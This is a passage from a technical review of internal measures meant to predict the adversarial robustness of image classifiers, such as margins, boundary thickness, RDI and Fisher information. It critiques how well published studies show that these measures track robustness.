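The input margin ignores how quickly the model's probabilities change near the boundary. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of this called boundary thickness. It uses a straight line from an image to an adversarial version of that image, aimed at a random target class. Boundary thickness is the length of the part of the line where the probability of the original class minus that of the target class lies between two chosen values, α and β, averaged over images. The paper's experiments on standard models used 0 and 0.75. If the line instead ends at the nearest boundary point and the chosen values are 0 and 1, this length for a single image is its input margin, and the smallest such length over a dataset is the dataset's margin.

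For a two-class linear classifier with sigmoid probabilities, the difference in probability reaches 0.75 when the score is about 1.95. The thickness is therefore about 1.95/‖w‖₂ for any line long enough to cross the whole zone, however far the input is from the boundary. For the toy classifier, this is about 0.52.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, gave the thickest boundaries, followed by ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and then ordinary training without it. Accuracy on images with noise, blur and other common corruptions followed the same order in every architecture they tested, but this comparison did not cover adversarial attacks. Among adversarially trained networks, they found that thicker boundaries went with a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images,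 while the margin did not distinguish these networks. A small gap is desirable but doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, because a model can do equally badly on both sets.

Unlike the input margin, thickness also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all of a network's logits by 2 leaves every prediction and decision boundary unchanged, but it makes the probabilities change more gradually as the input changes. In the linear case, the thickness doubles. Mixup's blended labels encourage such gradual changes, so some of the extra thickness that Yang and colleagues measured may reflect less confident predictions rather than boundaries that are harder to reach. A fair comparison would first adjust each model's logits to a common level of confidence.

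## Margins and class separation in the network's features

The distance from an image to a decision boundary is hard to compute because the boundary curves through thousands of input dimensions. In the last layer's feature space, the boundary between any two classes is flat because the logits are linear functions of the feature vector, so the distance from a feature vector to the boundary has an exact formula. Several measures use this formula, so they need only one pass through the network per image and no attack. However, they measure distance in feature space, whereas an attacker changes the image.

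### The feature margin and the logit margin

Let h be the part of the network that turns an image x into its feature vector z = h(x). Class k has weights wₖ and a bias bₖ in the last layer, so its logit is fₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ. The last layer is therefore a linear classifier whose input is z, and the formula for linear classifiers gives the ℓ2 distance from z to the boundary between the predicted class i and a rival class j:

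(fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂

The feature margin is the smallest of these distances over all rivals. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, without the denominator. If the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, the denominator is the same number C for every pair, and the feature margin is the logit margin divided by C. For example, a logit margin of 3 with C = 1.5 gives a feature margin of 2. If the weight vectors are unevenly spaced, the logit margin is only an approximate measure of the feature margin.

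Both margins depend on scale. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles the logit margin but leaves the feature margin and every prediction unchanged. Doubling the features and halving the last layer's weights doubles the feature margin and leaves the logit margin unchanged. Neither change affects how images rank by margin within one network, but either can change which of two networks has the larger margin.

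### From the features back to the input

The link to the input is the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. This is the smallest number L for which

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, so it is the fastest rate at which the features can change as the input moves. Let x′ be the point on the decision boundary nearest to the image x. The features of x′ lie on a boundary in feature space, so they are at least the feature margin away from h(x). They are also at most L times the input margin away. Therefore

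input margin ≥ feature margin / L

For example, the feature map h(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁, 20x₂) multiplies changes in the first input by 2 and changes in the second by 20. No direction has a larger factor than 20, so L is 20. If the feature margin is 2, the inequality guarantees an input margin of at least 0.1. The input margin is exactly 0.1 if the only boundary lies in the direction of the second feature, but it is 1, ten times the guaranteed distance, if the only boundary lies in the direction of the first.

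The guarantee doesn't depend on the scale of the features, because doubling them doubles both the margin and L. However, L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper limit, but it is usually too large for the guarantee to be useful. Estimating slopes from random samples has the same weaknesses as CLEVER.

### Margin consistency

Ranking the images within one network may not require L at all. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the smaller input margin also has the smaller logit margin:

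d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) ⇔ d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

Here d_in is the input margin and d_out the logit margin. The logit margin can provably flag fragile images without error if and only if the model is margin-consistent, meaning that both margins rank images in the same order. Every attack budget then has a matching threshold on the logit margin that separates the images whose predicted class an attacker could change from the rest. If the two margins rank even one pair of images in opposite orders, a budget between their input margins leaves only one of them vulnerable, and no threshold on the logit margin separates the two correctly.

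A finite Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that logit margins rank images in the same order as input margins. If the logit margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, an image with an input margin of 0.1 can have a logit margin of up to 1, and an image with an input margin of 0.3 can have one of up to 3. The first could have a logit margin of 0.9 and the second 0.5, which reverses the order of their input margins.

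Real models can only come close, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's τ. This rank correlation is the share of image pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means 87.5% of pairs agree. They tested 32 adversarially trained models, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most came from RobustBench. To estimate the input margins of all 10,000 test images, they ran FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack, with no limit on perturbation size. The share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 differed from AutoAttack accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, so the estimates are good enough for this purpose.

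For 30 of the 32 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fragile image scores as more fragile than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing gives 50%. False alarms are robust images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the fragile ones. A WideResNet is a ResNet with more neurons per layer.

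| Model | Score | τ | AUROC (%) | False alarms (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training | Logit margin | 0.75 | 95.4 | 23.2 | 36.9 |
| Most robust model tested | Logit margin | 0.73 | 96.9 | 17.9 | 67.7 |
| Model with the highest τ | Logit margin | 0.82 | 97.9 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| WideResNet-28-4, margin maximisation | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5 | 82.6 | 41.4 |
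| | Learned score | 0.57 | 88.5 | 51.1 | |
| WideResNet-28-10, margin maximisation | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| | Learned score | 0.62 | 93.7 | 33.0 | |

This is strong evidence that the logit margin can flag fragile inputs in most adversarially trained networks. An operator could use the margin to choose which images to test with a full attack or formal verification. Ngnawé and colleagues also report that, for margin-consistent models, attacking a small part of the test set is enough to estimate robust accuracy well.

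The logit margin can't be used to rank models, though. The first two models in the table have almost the same τ, but their robust accuracies differ by 31 points. A high τ means only that a model's logit margins rank its own images correctly.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the feature map behaves locally like an isometry, a map that preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. Within one network, the input margin would then be the same multiple of the feature margin for every image. This fits their measurements, in which the input margin correlates with the distance between an image's features and those of its closest adversarial example, and that distance correlates with the logit margin. But the constant factor can differ between networks, which would explain why the logit margin is a good indicator of the input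 margin within a model but not between models.

### Where margin consistency fails

The two exceptions in the table both come from training methods that enlarge input margins directly. Two models are too few to show that the methods are the cause, but it is plausible, because a method can push the boundary away from individual images without raising their logit margins in proportion. After training on a margin, it therefore makes sense to check that the logit margin still flags vulnerable images.

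The WideResNet-28-10 is probably the same network that had the widest uncertainty span in the tests by Ledda and colleagues, since both have a robust accuracy of 63.89%. If so, a model with respectable robust accuracy did badly on two tests of whether its outputs show which inputs to distrust.

For both exceptions, the features still contained much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to predict the input margin from the feature vector, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated with FAB. Its prediction, the learned score in the table, raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The score takes almost no compute to run, but it isn't attack-free because its training data come from an attack.

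The results don't cover an attacker who knows about the flag. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the adversarial examples from FAB had logit margins well below the detection thresholds, so the flag would catch them too. But this is almost bound to happen, because FAB stops just past the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are nearly tied. An attacker with some perturbation budget left could push the image further into the wrong class and raise its logit margin.

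Standard models are outside the scope of these tests. When an attacker can change the prediction on every image, there is nothing to flag.

### ROBY and RDI

While the logit margin describes one image at a time, ROBY and RDI describe how all the test images are arranged in feature space. Both are based on the idea that if each class's images form a tight cluster and the clusters are far apart, most images should be far from a boundary.

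In *ROBY*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) combine the compactness of each class with the separation between classes. They measure compactness as the average distance from a class's feature vectors to their centre, and separation as the average distance between the centres of different classes. They tested ten architectures and reported that the score matched the success rate of a strong gradient attack and took 1% as much computing time.

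Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, object that ROBY rescales its distances separately inside each model, so two models' scores have no common scale. ROBY also compares every pair of classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose 200 classes make 19,900 pairs, it took 220 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for their own measure. On their six CIFAR-10 networks, ROBY had almost no relation to robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.09 (calculated from their figures so that 1 would be a perfect result). These tests come from the developers of a competing measure, but the objection about scale doesn't depend on the tests.

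Their alternative, the Robustness Difference Index (RDI), works as follows:

1. Group the test images by predicted class, and average the feature vectors in each group to get its centre.
2. Calculate the average distance from the feature vectors in a group to their centre, then average over the classes. This is the distance within classes.
3. Average the class centres to get an overall centre, and calculate the average distance from the class centres to it. This is the distance between classes.
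4. Combine the two:

RDI = (between − within) / max(between, within)

With a distance of 6 between classes and 2 within them, RDI is (6 − 2)/6, or about 0.67. If the distance within classes rises to 3, RDI falls to 0.5. If it rises to 8, RDI is (6 − 8)/8 = −0.25. Multiplying all the features by 10 leaves RDI unchanged because the factor cancels, but rescaling individual features can change it. Song and colleagues describe the feature vector as the output of the penultimate layer, but they also give it one entry per class, which fits the logits better.

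They tested six convolutional architectures on four image datasets, and the same six plus a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet. For each network they averaged the success rates of four attacks: PGD, RFGSM (another gradient attack, run for as many steps as PGD), CW and Square Attack. They also tested five speech-recognition networks with an attack on audio. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy under attack (%) | RDI |
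|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.3 | 8.9 | 0.395 |
| ResNet-101 | 83.4 | 16.4 | 0.432 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 18.8 | 0.442 |
| DenseNet-121 | 84.0 | 20.3 | 0.445 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.1 | 21.8 | 0.475 |
| AlexNet | 80.8 | 25.2 | 0.485 |

On all six datasets, RDI ranks the networks in exactly the order of their accuracy under attack. This gives a rank correlation of 1 on each dataset, which would be very unlikely by chance.

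One reason to doubt that RDI ranked the networks by robustness is that the attack success rate counts every error on an attacked image, including images the network already got wrong, so it depends partly on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy alone predicts the order of the six networks by attack success rate perfectly, as RDI does, and on Tiny-ImageNet it gets only one pair of neighbours wrong. But clean accuracy can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, where AlexNet has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack.

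The attacks on CIFAR-10 were also weak. PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a colour value by only 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the budget of 0.1. That budget is more than three times the usual 8/255, yet the networks in the table classified between 9% and 27% of images correctly under PGD. A strong attack normally reduces a standard model's accuracy to zero, as it did with Guo and colleagues' ResNet-18. RDI may therefore have ranked the networks by how long they resisted an attack that stopped too early.

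In a separate test, Song and colleagues found that adversarial training raised RDI in almost every network on the five image datasets. This fits the idea behind the measure, but telling standard models from adversarially trained ones is easy. They did not test whether RDI can rank several robust models.

Averaged over the six architectures, RDI took 4.4 seconds and the PGD evaluation took 133 seconds, 30 times as long. The PGD evaluation took 33 times as long as RDI for DenseNet-161, but only 3.4 times as long for AlexNet.

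### The same features with different slopes

RDI uses only the features of clean images, so it has no information about how quickly the features change between one image and the next. A small example shows how much this can matter. Let the input be a single number, with two images of class A at 0.1 and 0.3 and two of class B at 0.7 and 0.9. Each network has one feature, and it predicts A when the feature is negative and B when it is positive. The first network computes

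h₁(x) = 20x − 10

which gives the four images the features −8, −4, 4 and 8. The second computes

h₂(x) = 20x − 10 + 20 sin(10πx)

The sine is zero at all four images, so their features are the same as before. In both networks the class centres are −6 and 6, the distance between classes is 6, the distance within them is 2, and RDI is 0.67. ROBY and the feature margins are also identical.

In the first network, the only boundary is at 0.5, so the input margins are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. In the second, the feature changes by about 608 per unit of input near each image, and the margins are about 0.014, 0.007, 0.007 and 0.014. At a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the first network has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second has 0%. The Lipschitz inequality reflects this difference through L, which is 20 in the first network and about 648 in the second. RDI does not include L.

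RDI could still correlate with robustness, for at least three reasons. First, networks trained on the same data by similar methods may have similar slopes, in which case their ranking would depend on the feature distances. Second, the distance within classes may carry some indirect information about slope, because a network that reacts strongly to small differences will spread out photographs of the same class, although natural photographs differ in other directions than the ones an attacker uses. Third, adversarial training could improve both quantities by making the features less sensitive and grouping them more tightly. In that case RDI would be a by-product of robustness, and raising it on purpose might not make a network more robust.

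Ordinary training can probably raise RDI without improving robustness. When training continues long after a network fits its training images, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. The distance within classes then approaches zero on those images, and RDI approaches its maximum of 1. Yet *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* found that the boundary moves closer to the images late in training. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that neural collapse could also threaten margin consistency, because an image's distance from its class centre may encode its distance from the boundary.

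*Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) provides a more direct test. It gives each class its own block of features and trains a ResNet-18 without adversarial examples, penalizing activity in the other blocks. It measures class separation with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which divides the scatter between classes by the scatter within them and is therefore closely related to RDI. On CIFAR-100, the ratio rose from 0.77 with ordinary training to 2.44 with the penalty.

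Samanta and colleagues ran the attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the penalty also made most class clusters more compact. The network with the penalty did better than the standard one under random noise and the single-step attack FGSM, but about the same under 20-step PGD. They conclude that the new geometry doesn't protect against iterative attacks. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that better class separation makes a network robust.

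Their paper also derives what it calls certified robustness. If a perturbation of the features is smaller than a certain margin, the prediction can't change. This is correct under their assumptions, but the margin is a distance in feature space. It must be divided by L to give a bound on an attacker's changes to the input, and the penalty doesn't keep L small.

### The sensitivity of the last layer

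The last layer also affects robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares the usual last layer, which multiplies the features by each class's weights, with one that picks the class whose centre is nearest. The paper defines sensitivity as the relative change in a class's score when the features move. In high dimensions, a feature vector is nearly perpendicular to the weights of most classes. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average angle was 90.0° for the wrong classes and 66.8° for the right one. The usual layer's scores are therefore often close to zero, so a small movement in the features causes a large relative change in them. Distances to class centres are rarely close to zero, so they change less in relative terms.

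This argument doesn't by itself establish a larger margin. With cₖ for the centre of class k,

‖z − cₖ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2cₖ · z + ‖cₖ‖²

The ‖z‖² term in the squared distance ‖z − cₖ‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest linear score 2cₖ · z − ‖cₖ‖². A nearest-centre classifier with fixed centres therefore has flat boundaries in feature space, like an ordinary last layer, and the same margin formula applies. It can be more robust if its boundaries lie in better places, but a smaller relative change in its scores isn't enough to make it so.

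The experiments are more informative because they keep the feature map fixed. Wang took published adversarially trained models, froze their existing parameters and fine-tuned only a new classifier, which mixes centres from the whole dataset with centres computed from the batch under test. Robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, by 0.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and by 1.5 to 2.7 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell in all four CIFAR-10 models. A plain nearest-centre layer did much worse on ImageNet, where it lowered one model's robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%.

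If the gains are real, they show that robustness can change while the features, and therefore L, stay the same. But they may be due to gradient masking, because the new classifier assigns images to classes in a step with no useful gradient, and the centres jump when an assignment changes. Wang acknowledges this, attacks two smoother stand-ins for the model, and runs Square Attack on the model itself. Most of the gains are only a few points, and an attack designed for the complete classifier might still remove them, as one did for MeanSparse.

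### Estimating the missing slope with Fisher information

A measure that includes the slope should avoid RDI's main weakness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose one based on how fast the model's probabilities change as the image moves. With pₖ for the predicted probability of class k and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the image, the Fisher information matrix is

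F(x) = Σₖ pₖ (∇ log pₖ)(∇ log pₖ)ᵀ

For a small perturbation δ, ½ δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the perturbation. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The largest eigenvalue of F, written ‖F‖₂, measures how much the predictions change in the worst direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues average ‖F‖₂ over images to get R_norm, where lower should mean more robust, and average 1/‖F‖₂ to get R_spec, where higher should mean more robust.

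With two classes, the formula reduces to

‖F‖₂ = p(1 − p) · ‖∇g‖²

where g is the logit gap and p the probability of the predicted class. When the model is confident, p(1 − p) is close to e⁻ᵍ. The measure therefore combines the logit margin with the slope, and it would tell the two networks in the sine example apart.

It combines them in a way that depends on the scale of the logits, however. The toy classifier from the start has a score of 0.7 for the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and the squared norm of its weights is 14. Multiplying its score by a constant moves no boundary, so the ℓ2 distance stays at 0.187, but the Fisher norm changes greatly:

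| Score multiplied by | Probability of "cat" | Fisher norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.668 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 0.802 | 8.89 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.005 |

An overconfident model can look almost perfectly robust because its saturated softmax makes the probabilities nearly constant around an image without moving the decision boundary. This is a form of gradient masking. R_spec is especially vulnerable to it because it averages reciprocals, so a few images with very confident predictions and tiny Fisher norms can dominate the result.

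The main experiment compared four networks, all adversarially trained with CW, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Both attacks took 20 steps, and PGD had a budget of 8/255.

| Network | CW success (%) | PGD success (%) | R_norm | R_spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 54.6 | 94.8 | 2.18 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 23.0 | 89.2 | 0.77 | 124.6 |
| ViT-B-16 (vision transformer) | 39.4 | 97.0 | 0.61 | 77.4 |
| VGG-16 | 14.3 | 56.0 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |

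R_spec ranks the networks in the same order as their robustness under CW, and its rank correlation with robustness under PGD is 0.8. For R_norm, the correlations are 0.8 with CW and 0.4 with PGD. Zhang, Li and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had trained against a different attack. But an attack that a network hasn't trained against is the better test, as Bastani and colleagues found when they measured robustness with two attacks. The evidence is weak because the experiment covers only four networks and has no AutoAttack results. R_norm also ranked the networks in the same order as a plain gradient norm, so the experiment doesn't show that weighting the slope by the probabilities improves the ranking.

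The paper also predicts a fragility ranking from the architectures alone, by multiplying upper limits on the slope of each layer. It ranks DenseNet-121 as the most fragile, followed by VGG-16, ResNet-18 and the transformer. In the experiment, however, VGG-16 was the most robust under both attacks. Upper limits on the slopes depend on the trained weights, and they can be too far above the actual slopes to be informative.

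The measure also does not save time. On CIFAR-100, computing it from the gradients took 3.2 times as long as the PGD attack for ResNet-18 and 1.3 times as long for the transformer. A second version needs only the model's outputs and estimates the slope along random directions. For ResNet-18, it gave 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.73 from the gradient version, and 0.0056 on a set of chest X-rays, compared with 5.95. These estimates are much lower because random directions miss the steepest one, for the same reason that they overstate the distance to the boundary in EBD.

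## Testing whether a measure predicts robustness

Many of the correlations between internal measures and robustness come from only four to six models. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, averages zero for a measure unrelated to robustness, but its standard deviation is 0.41 with five models, 0.25 with ten and 0.13 with thirty. A τ of 0.4 could therefore easily arise by chance with five models, but is unlikely to with thirty. A fair test also depends on which models are compared, which attack is used to measure robustness, and how well a simpler predictor does.

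### The yardstick and the simple alternatives

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The checklist advises evaluators to adapt the attack to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each attack has converged, meaning that more steps would find hardly any more errors. Attacks also differ in quality. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which allows every gradient attack the same number of queries to the model and compares the perturbations each one finds with the smallest found by any attack.

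A strong attack can leave standard models with accuracies too similar to rank. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without robust training below 10% accuracy, and it used the milder FGSM and PGD attacks instead. These separate the models better, but the resulting ranking may reflect resistance to weak attacks. It is probably better to keep the strong attack and reduce the perturbation budget, or to compare how far a minimum-distance attack must move an input to change each model's prediction.

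A new measure should also beat the obvious alternatives. Clean accuracy takes very little compute, and on one dataset it ranked the networks in the RDI study as well as RDI did. PGD on a small sample of images is harder to beat. The PGD evaluation in *RDI* took 30 times as long as the index, so running PGD on a thirtieth of the images would take about as long as computing RDI on all of them. For a test set of 10,000 images, that is 333 images, enough to estimate accuracy with a standard error of at most 2.7 percentage points. A fast internal measure is useful only if it ranks models better than this rough estimate does, or if it works where PGD can't, for example without labels.

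### Mixing standard and adversarially trained models

The easiest way to get a high correlation is to put standard and adversarially trained models in the same comparison. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Model | Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 1 | 0.12 |
| B | Standard | 2 | 0.14 |
| C | Standard | 3 | 0.11 |
| D | Standard | 4 | 0.13 |
| E | Adversarial | 48 | 0.42 |
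| F | Adversarial | 50 | 0.44 |
| G | Adversarial | 52 | 0.41 |
| H | Adversarial | 54 | 0.43 |

Across all eight models, the Pearson correlation between the measure and robust accuracy is 0.99, but it is exactly zero among the four standard models and among the four adversarially trained ones. The measure therefore shows only which kind of training a model had, which whoever trained it already knows. A label for the kind of training would correlate even better with robust accuracy.

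Rank correlations reduce the illusion but don't remove it. Of the 28 pairs of models in the table, 16 contain one model of each kind, and the measure orders all 16 correctly. It orders only half of the other 12 correctly, which is no better than guessing, yet the overall τ is still 0.57.

*RDI* compares standard networks with adversarially trained ones, so its test is open to this objection, as is much of the evidence for neuron sensitivity. Calculating the correlation separately within each group avoids the problem. RobustBench is a convenient source of models for this because, as Bunzel notes, it contains only robust models.

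Network family matters as well as training method. In the coverage study by Dong and colleagues, correlations for GoogLeNet networks often had the opposite sign to those for other families. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined a similar problem in ordinary training. It used 1.6 million ranking evaluations to test 24 measures meant to predict how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Some measures looked dependable on average, but none worked in every training environment.

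### The comparison of 1,344 models

Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), did for adversarial training what few studies of internal measures have attempted. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models with every combination of eight settings:

- one of three architectures (a ResNet-18 and two WideResNets)
- standard training, ordinary adversarial training, TRADES or MART (a variant that pays more attention to misclassified images)
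- one or ten attack steps in training
- an ordinary optimiser or AWP
- one of four batch sizes
- with or without cropped and flipped images
- with or without extra data
- with or without early stopping

The total implies that 192 of the models had standard training. For each model, Kim and colleagues computed 17 measures on the training images and recomputed eight of them on attacked versions of those images. The measures cover the size of the weights, margins, the smoothness of the output, the effect of disturbing the weights, and gradients. They include boundary thickness but not neuron sensitivity, neuron uncertainty, coverage, EBD or RDI.

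The main target was the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, both under ten-step PGD at 8/255. A model can have a small gap without being robust. A standard model that fails on every attacked image has a gap of zero, the best possible value, while a model with robust accuracy of 100% on training images and 50% on test images has a gap of 50 points.

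To control for the training settings, Kim and colleagues averaged τ in two ways. The older statistic, ψ, computes τ within groups of models that differ in a single setting, then averages over the groups. They found these averages hard to interpret because τ varied so much between groups. This is partly because the number of attack steps took only two values, so each group that differs in that setting is a pair of models, whose τ can only be 1 or −1. Their own statistic, π, keeps one setting fixed and lets all the others vary. With the training method fixed, π is the kind of within-group test that the invented table shows is needed.

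These are some of the results over all models, and over the more robust ones alone (those with a mean loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images):

| Measure | τ with gap, all models | τ with gap, robust models | τ with test robust accuracy, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Probability margin, clean images | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
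| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Change in output under attack (KL divergence) | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.45 |
| Change in output per unit of input (local Lipschitz) | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| Norm of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Sensitivity to weight noise, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the others. On attacked images, this margin and the mean loss were the best predictors of the gap. Both remained predictive on more than 100 RobustBench models across three datasets, as did the norm of the input gradient. The gradient norm was also the best predictor among models with nearly the same loss on attacked images, with an average τ of −0.35, but it predicted robust accuracy itself poorly.

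Kim and colleagues conclude that enlarging margins beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation. The correlations they report between margins and the robust generalisation gap are weaker evidence for this than they look. The probability margin is positive exactly when the model classifies an image correctly, so its average on attacked training images rises with robust accuracy on those images, which is one of the two terms in the gap. This margin also correlates positively with robust accuracy on test images. Their scatter plot provides better evidence. The most robust models in it have a mean loss between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images, and the models with lower losses had mostly overfitted.

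For several measures, the sign of the correlation changed with the models compared or the target predicted. Over all models, boundary thickness was unrelated to the gap, but among the more robust models, thicker boundaries went with smaller gaps. The correlation was also strong among models with ordinary adversarial training, which Yang and colleagues had compared when they proposed the measure. Larger clean-image margins went with larger gaps and with slightly lower test robustness, probably because standard models are very confident on clean images.

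Sensitivity to weight noise provides a real example of the mixed-group fallacy. It is the reciprocal of the largest amount of random noise one can add to the weights before the error rate rises by ten percentage points. Over all models, its τ with test robust accuracy was 0.61, among the highest of any measure. With the training method fixed, the average τ fell to 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.57, so large that τ must have been negative for at least one method. Much of this is due to the formula, because a model that already gets every attacked image wrong can't do worse, however much noise one adds, so the measure is close to zero for every such model. The measure can therefore identify models without robustness, but it is little help in comparing the others.

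Mixing groups can also hide a correlation. The wider networks have larger weight norms than the ResNet-18, regardless of their gap. One measure based on these norms had a τ of 0.18 with the gap across all models but 0.37 within a single architecture.

Robust accuracy was much harder to predict than the gap. Regressions that combined the mean loss on attacked images with one other measure explained at least 86% of the variation in the gap, but at most 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy. With boundary thickness as the second measure, the regression explained 20% of the variation in test robust accuracy.

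### Circularity

All of these results come from testing the measures against robustness to PGD, and several of the measures also use PGD. Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps the experiments consistent. But if PGD fails on a model, it distorts the measure and the robustness estimate in the same direction, and the two agree because they share an error.

Suppose three models have robust accuracies of 50%, 40% and 5% under a strong attack. The third model masks its gradients, so its accuracy under PGD is 60%. The failed attack also barely changes its activations, so this model has the lowest neuron sensitivity when sensitivity is computed from the same PGD examples. If sensitivity and PGD accuracy both rank the other two models correctly, the two rankings match perfectly, and both place the least robust model first.

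Kim and colleagues relied on PGD because they estimated that AutoAttack would take at least a year on six graphics processors. For 30 RobustBench models, they compared the gap under PGD with the gap under AutoAttack and found an almost linear relation with two exceptions. One exception is a network trained with MMA, a method that maximises input margins directly. It is probably the same WideResNet-28-4 whose logit margins did not identify fragile images in the tests by Ngnawé and colleagues. The agreement on the other 28 is reassuring, but those are published defences that had already been tested with AutoAttack, unlike Kim and colleagues' own models. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues found that TRADES can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and other settings, and batch size is one of the settings that Kim and colleagues varied.

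The attack used in training can also make a measure look more predictive than it is. In their work on Fisher information, Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-18 with one trained on CW examples. The Fisher norm fell by 66% and the success rate of CW by 68%, and they point out how close the two figures are. But the success rate of PGD fell by only 13%. A reader who saw only the CW result could conclude that the measure works very well, when its drop matches only the drop for the attack used in training.

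An evaluator can avoid circularity by computing the measure with one attack and testing robustness with others, at least one of which doesn't use gradients. A measure that needs no attack doesn't share an attack's errors, unless it relies on gradients that gradient masking also distorts, as CLEVER does.

### Comparisons since 2023

*Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) still described finding a reliable measure of robust generalisation as a challenge, and more recent comparisons haven't resolved it.

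*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested whether models that resemble people are harder to fool. It compared robust accuracy at three budgets with scores on many benchmarks, including some for neural alignment, which is how closely a network's internal activity matches that of a brain. The average alignment score was only weakly correlated with robust accuracy. The correlation varied widely between benchmarks. For some, it changed considerably as the budget grew, so a correlation found at one budget may not hold at another.

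Talluri runs the within-group test that RDI lacked, using ten robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and reports a τ of 0.82 between the measure and AutoAttack accuracy. The five most robust models are also the five 70-layer networks, so network size alone would put 25 of the 45 pairs in the right order. The published values give a τ of 0.6 in one half and 0.8 in the other, so size doesn't fully explain the correlation. The evidence is still weak. The published values give an overall τ of 0.87, not 0.82, and the formula differs from the original RDI because it averages distances between pairs of class centres. Repeating the test on more models with the original formula would be very useful.

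*Position* (2025), on measures of ordinary generalisation, recommends a different kind of check, which is to audit measures for fragility. A network's performance on new images hardly changes with modest changes in its size, optimiser or stopping time, so a measure meant to explain this performance should be about as stable. The same audit would suit robustness measures. An evaluator could retrain a network from another random start, or rescale one of its layers, and see whether the measure changes while robust accuracy stays the same.

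### Which measures have evidence for which job

An internal measure can be used to rank models, locate weaknesses, flag fragile inputs or steer training. The table shows what the main studies tested for the first three uses. A dash marks a use that none of them tested.

| Measure | Ranking models | Locating weakness | Flagging fragile inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron sensitivity | Mostly standard against adversarially trained models | Damping of sensitive neurons, without matched controls | – |
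| Overlap of active neurons | Nine defences, with inconsistent accuracy figures | – | – |
| Neuron uncertainty | Curves for a few models, no correlation | – | – |
| Neuron coverage | 100 models, against CLEVER and Lipschitz scores | – | – |
| EBD | Five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models | Not applicable | – |
| Boundary thickness | 1,344 models, under PGD | Not applicable | – |
| Logit or probability margin | 1,344 models, under PGD | Not applicable | 32 robust models, successful on 30 |
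| RDI | Six or seven networks per dataset, and ten robust models | Not applicable | Not applicable |
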